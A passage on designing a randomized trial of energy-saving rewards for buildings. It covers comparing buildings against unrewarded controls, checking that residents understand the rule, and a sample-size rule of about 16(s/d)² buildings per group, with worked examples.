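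The utility could prevent baseline inflation by measuring each building's savings against buildings without rewards, instead of against the building's own past use. A short quiz would show whether residents understand the rule. At the end, the utility could stop the rewards but keep reading the meters for a few months to see whether the savings last.

The number of buildings depends on how small a difference the utility wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

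16 (s/d)²

buildings, where s is the standard deviation of the measure between buildings. If s is 10, detecting a difference of 5 takes 64 buildings per group, and detecting a difference of 2 takes 400. The difference between two sensible reward rules will probably be smaller than the difference between a reward and none, so a trial that is large enough to show that rewards work may be much too small to show that adapting them is worthwhile. If households don't affect one another, the utility could randomize them individually, which would make a large trial easier to organize.
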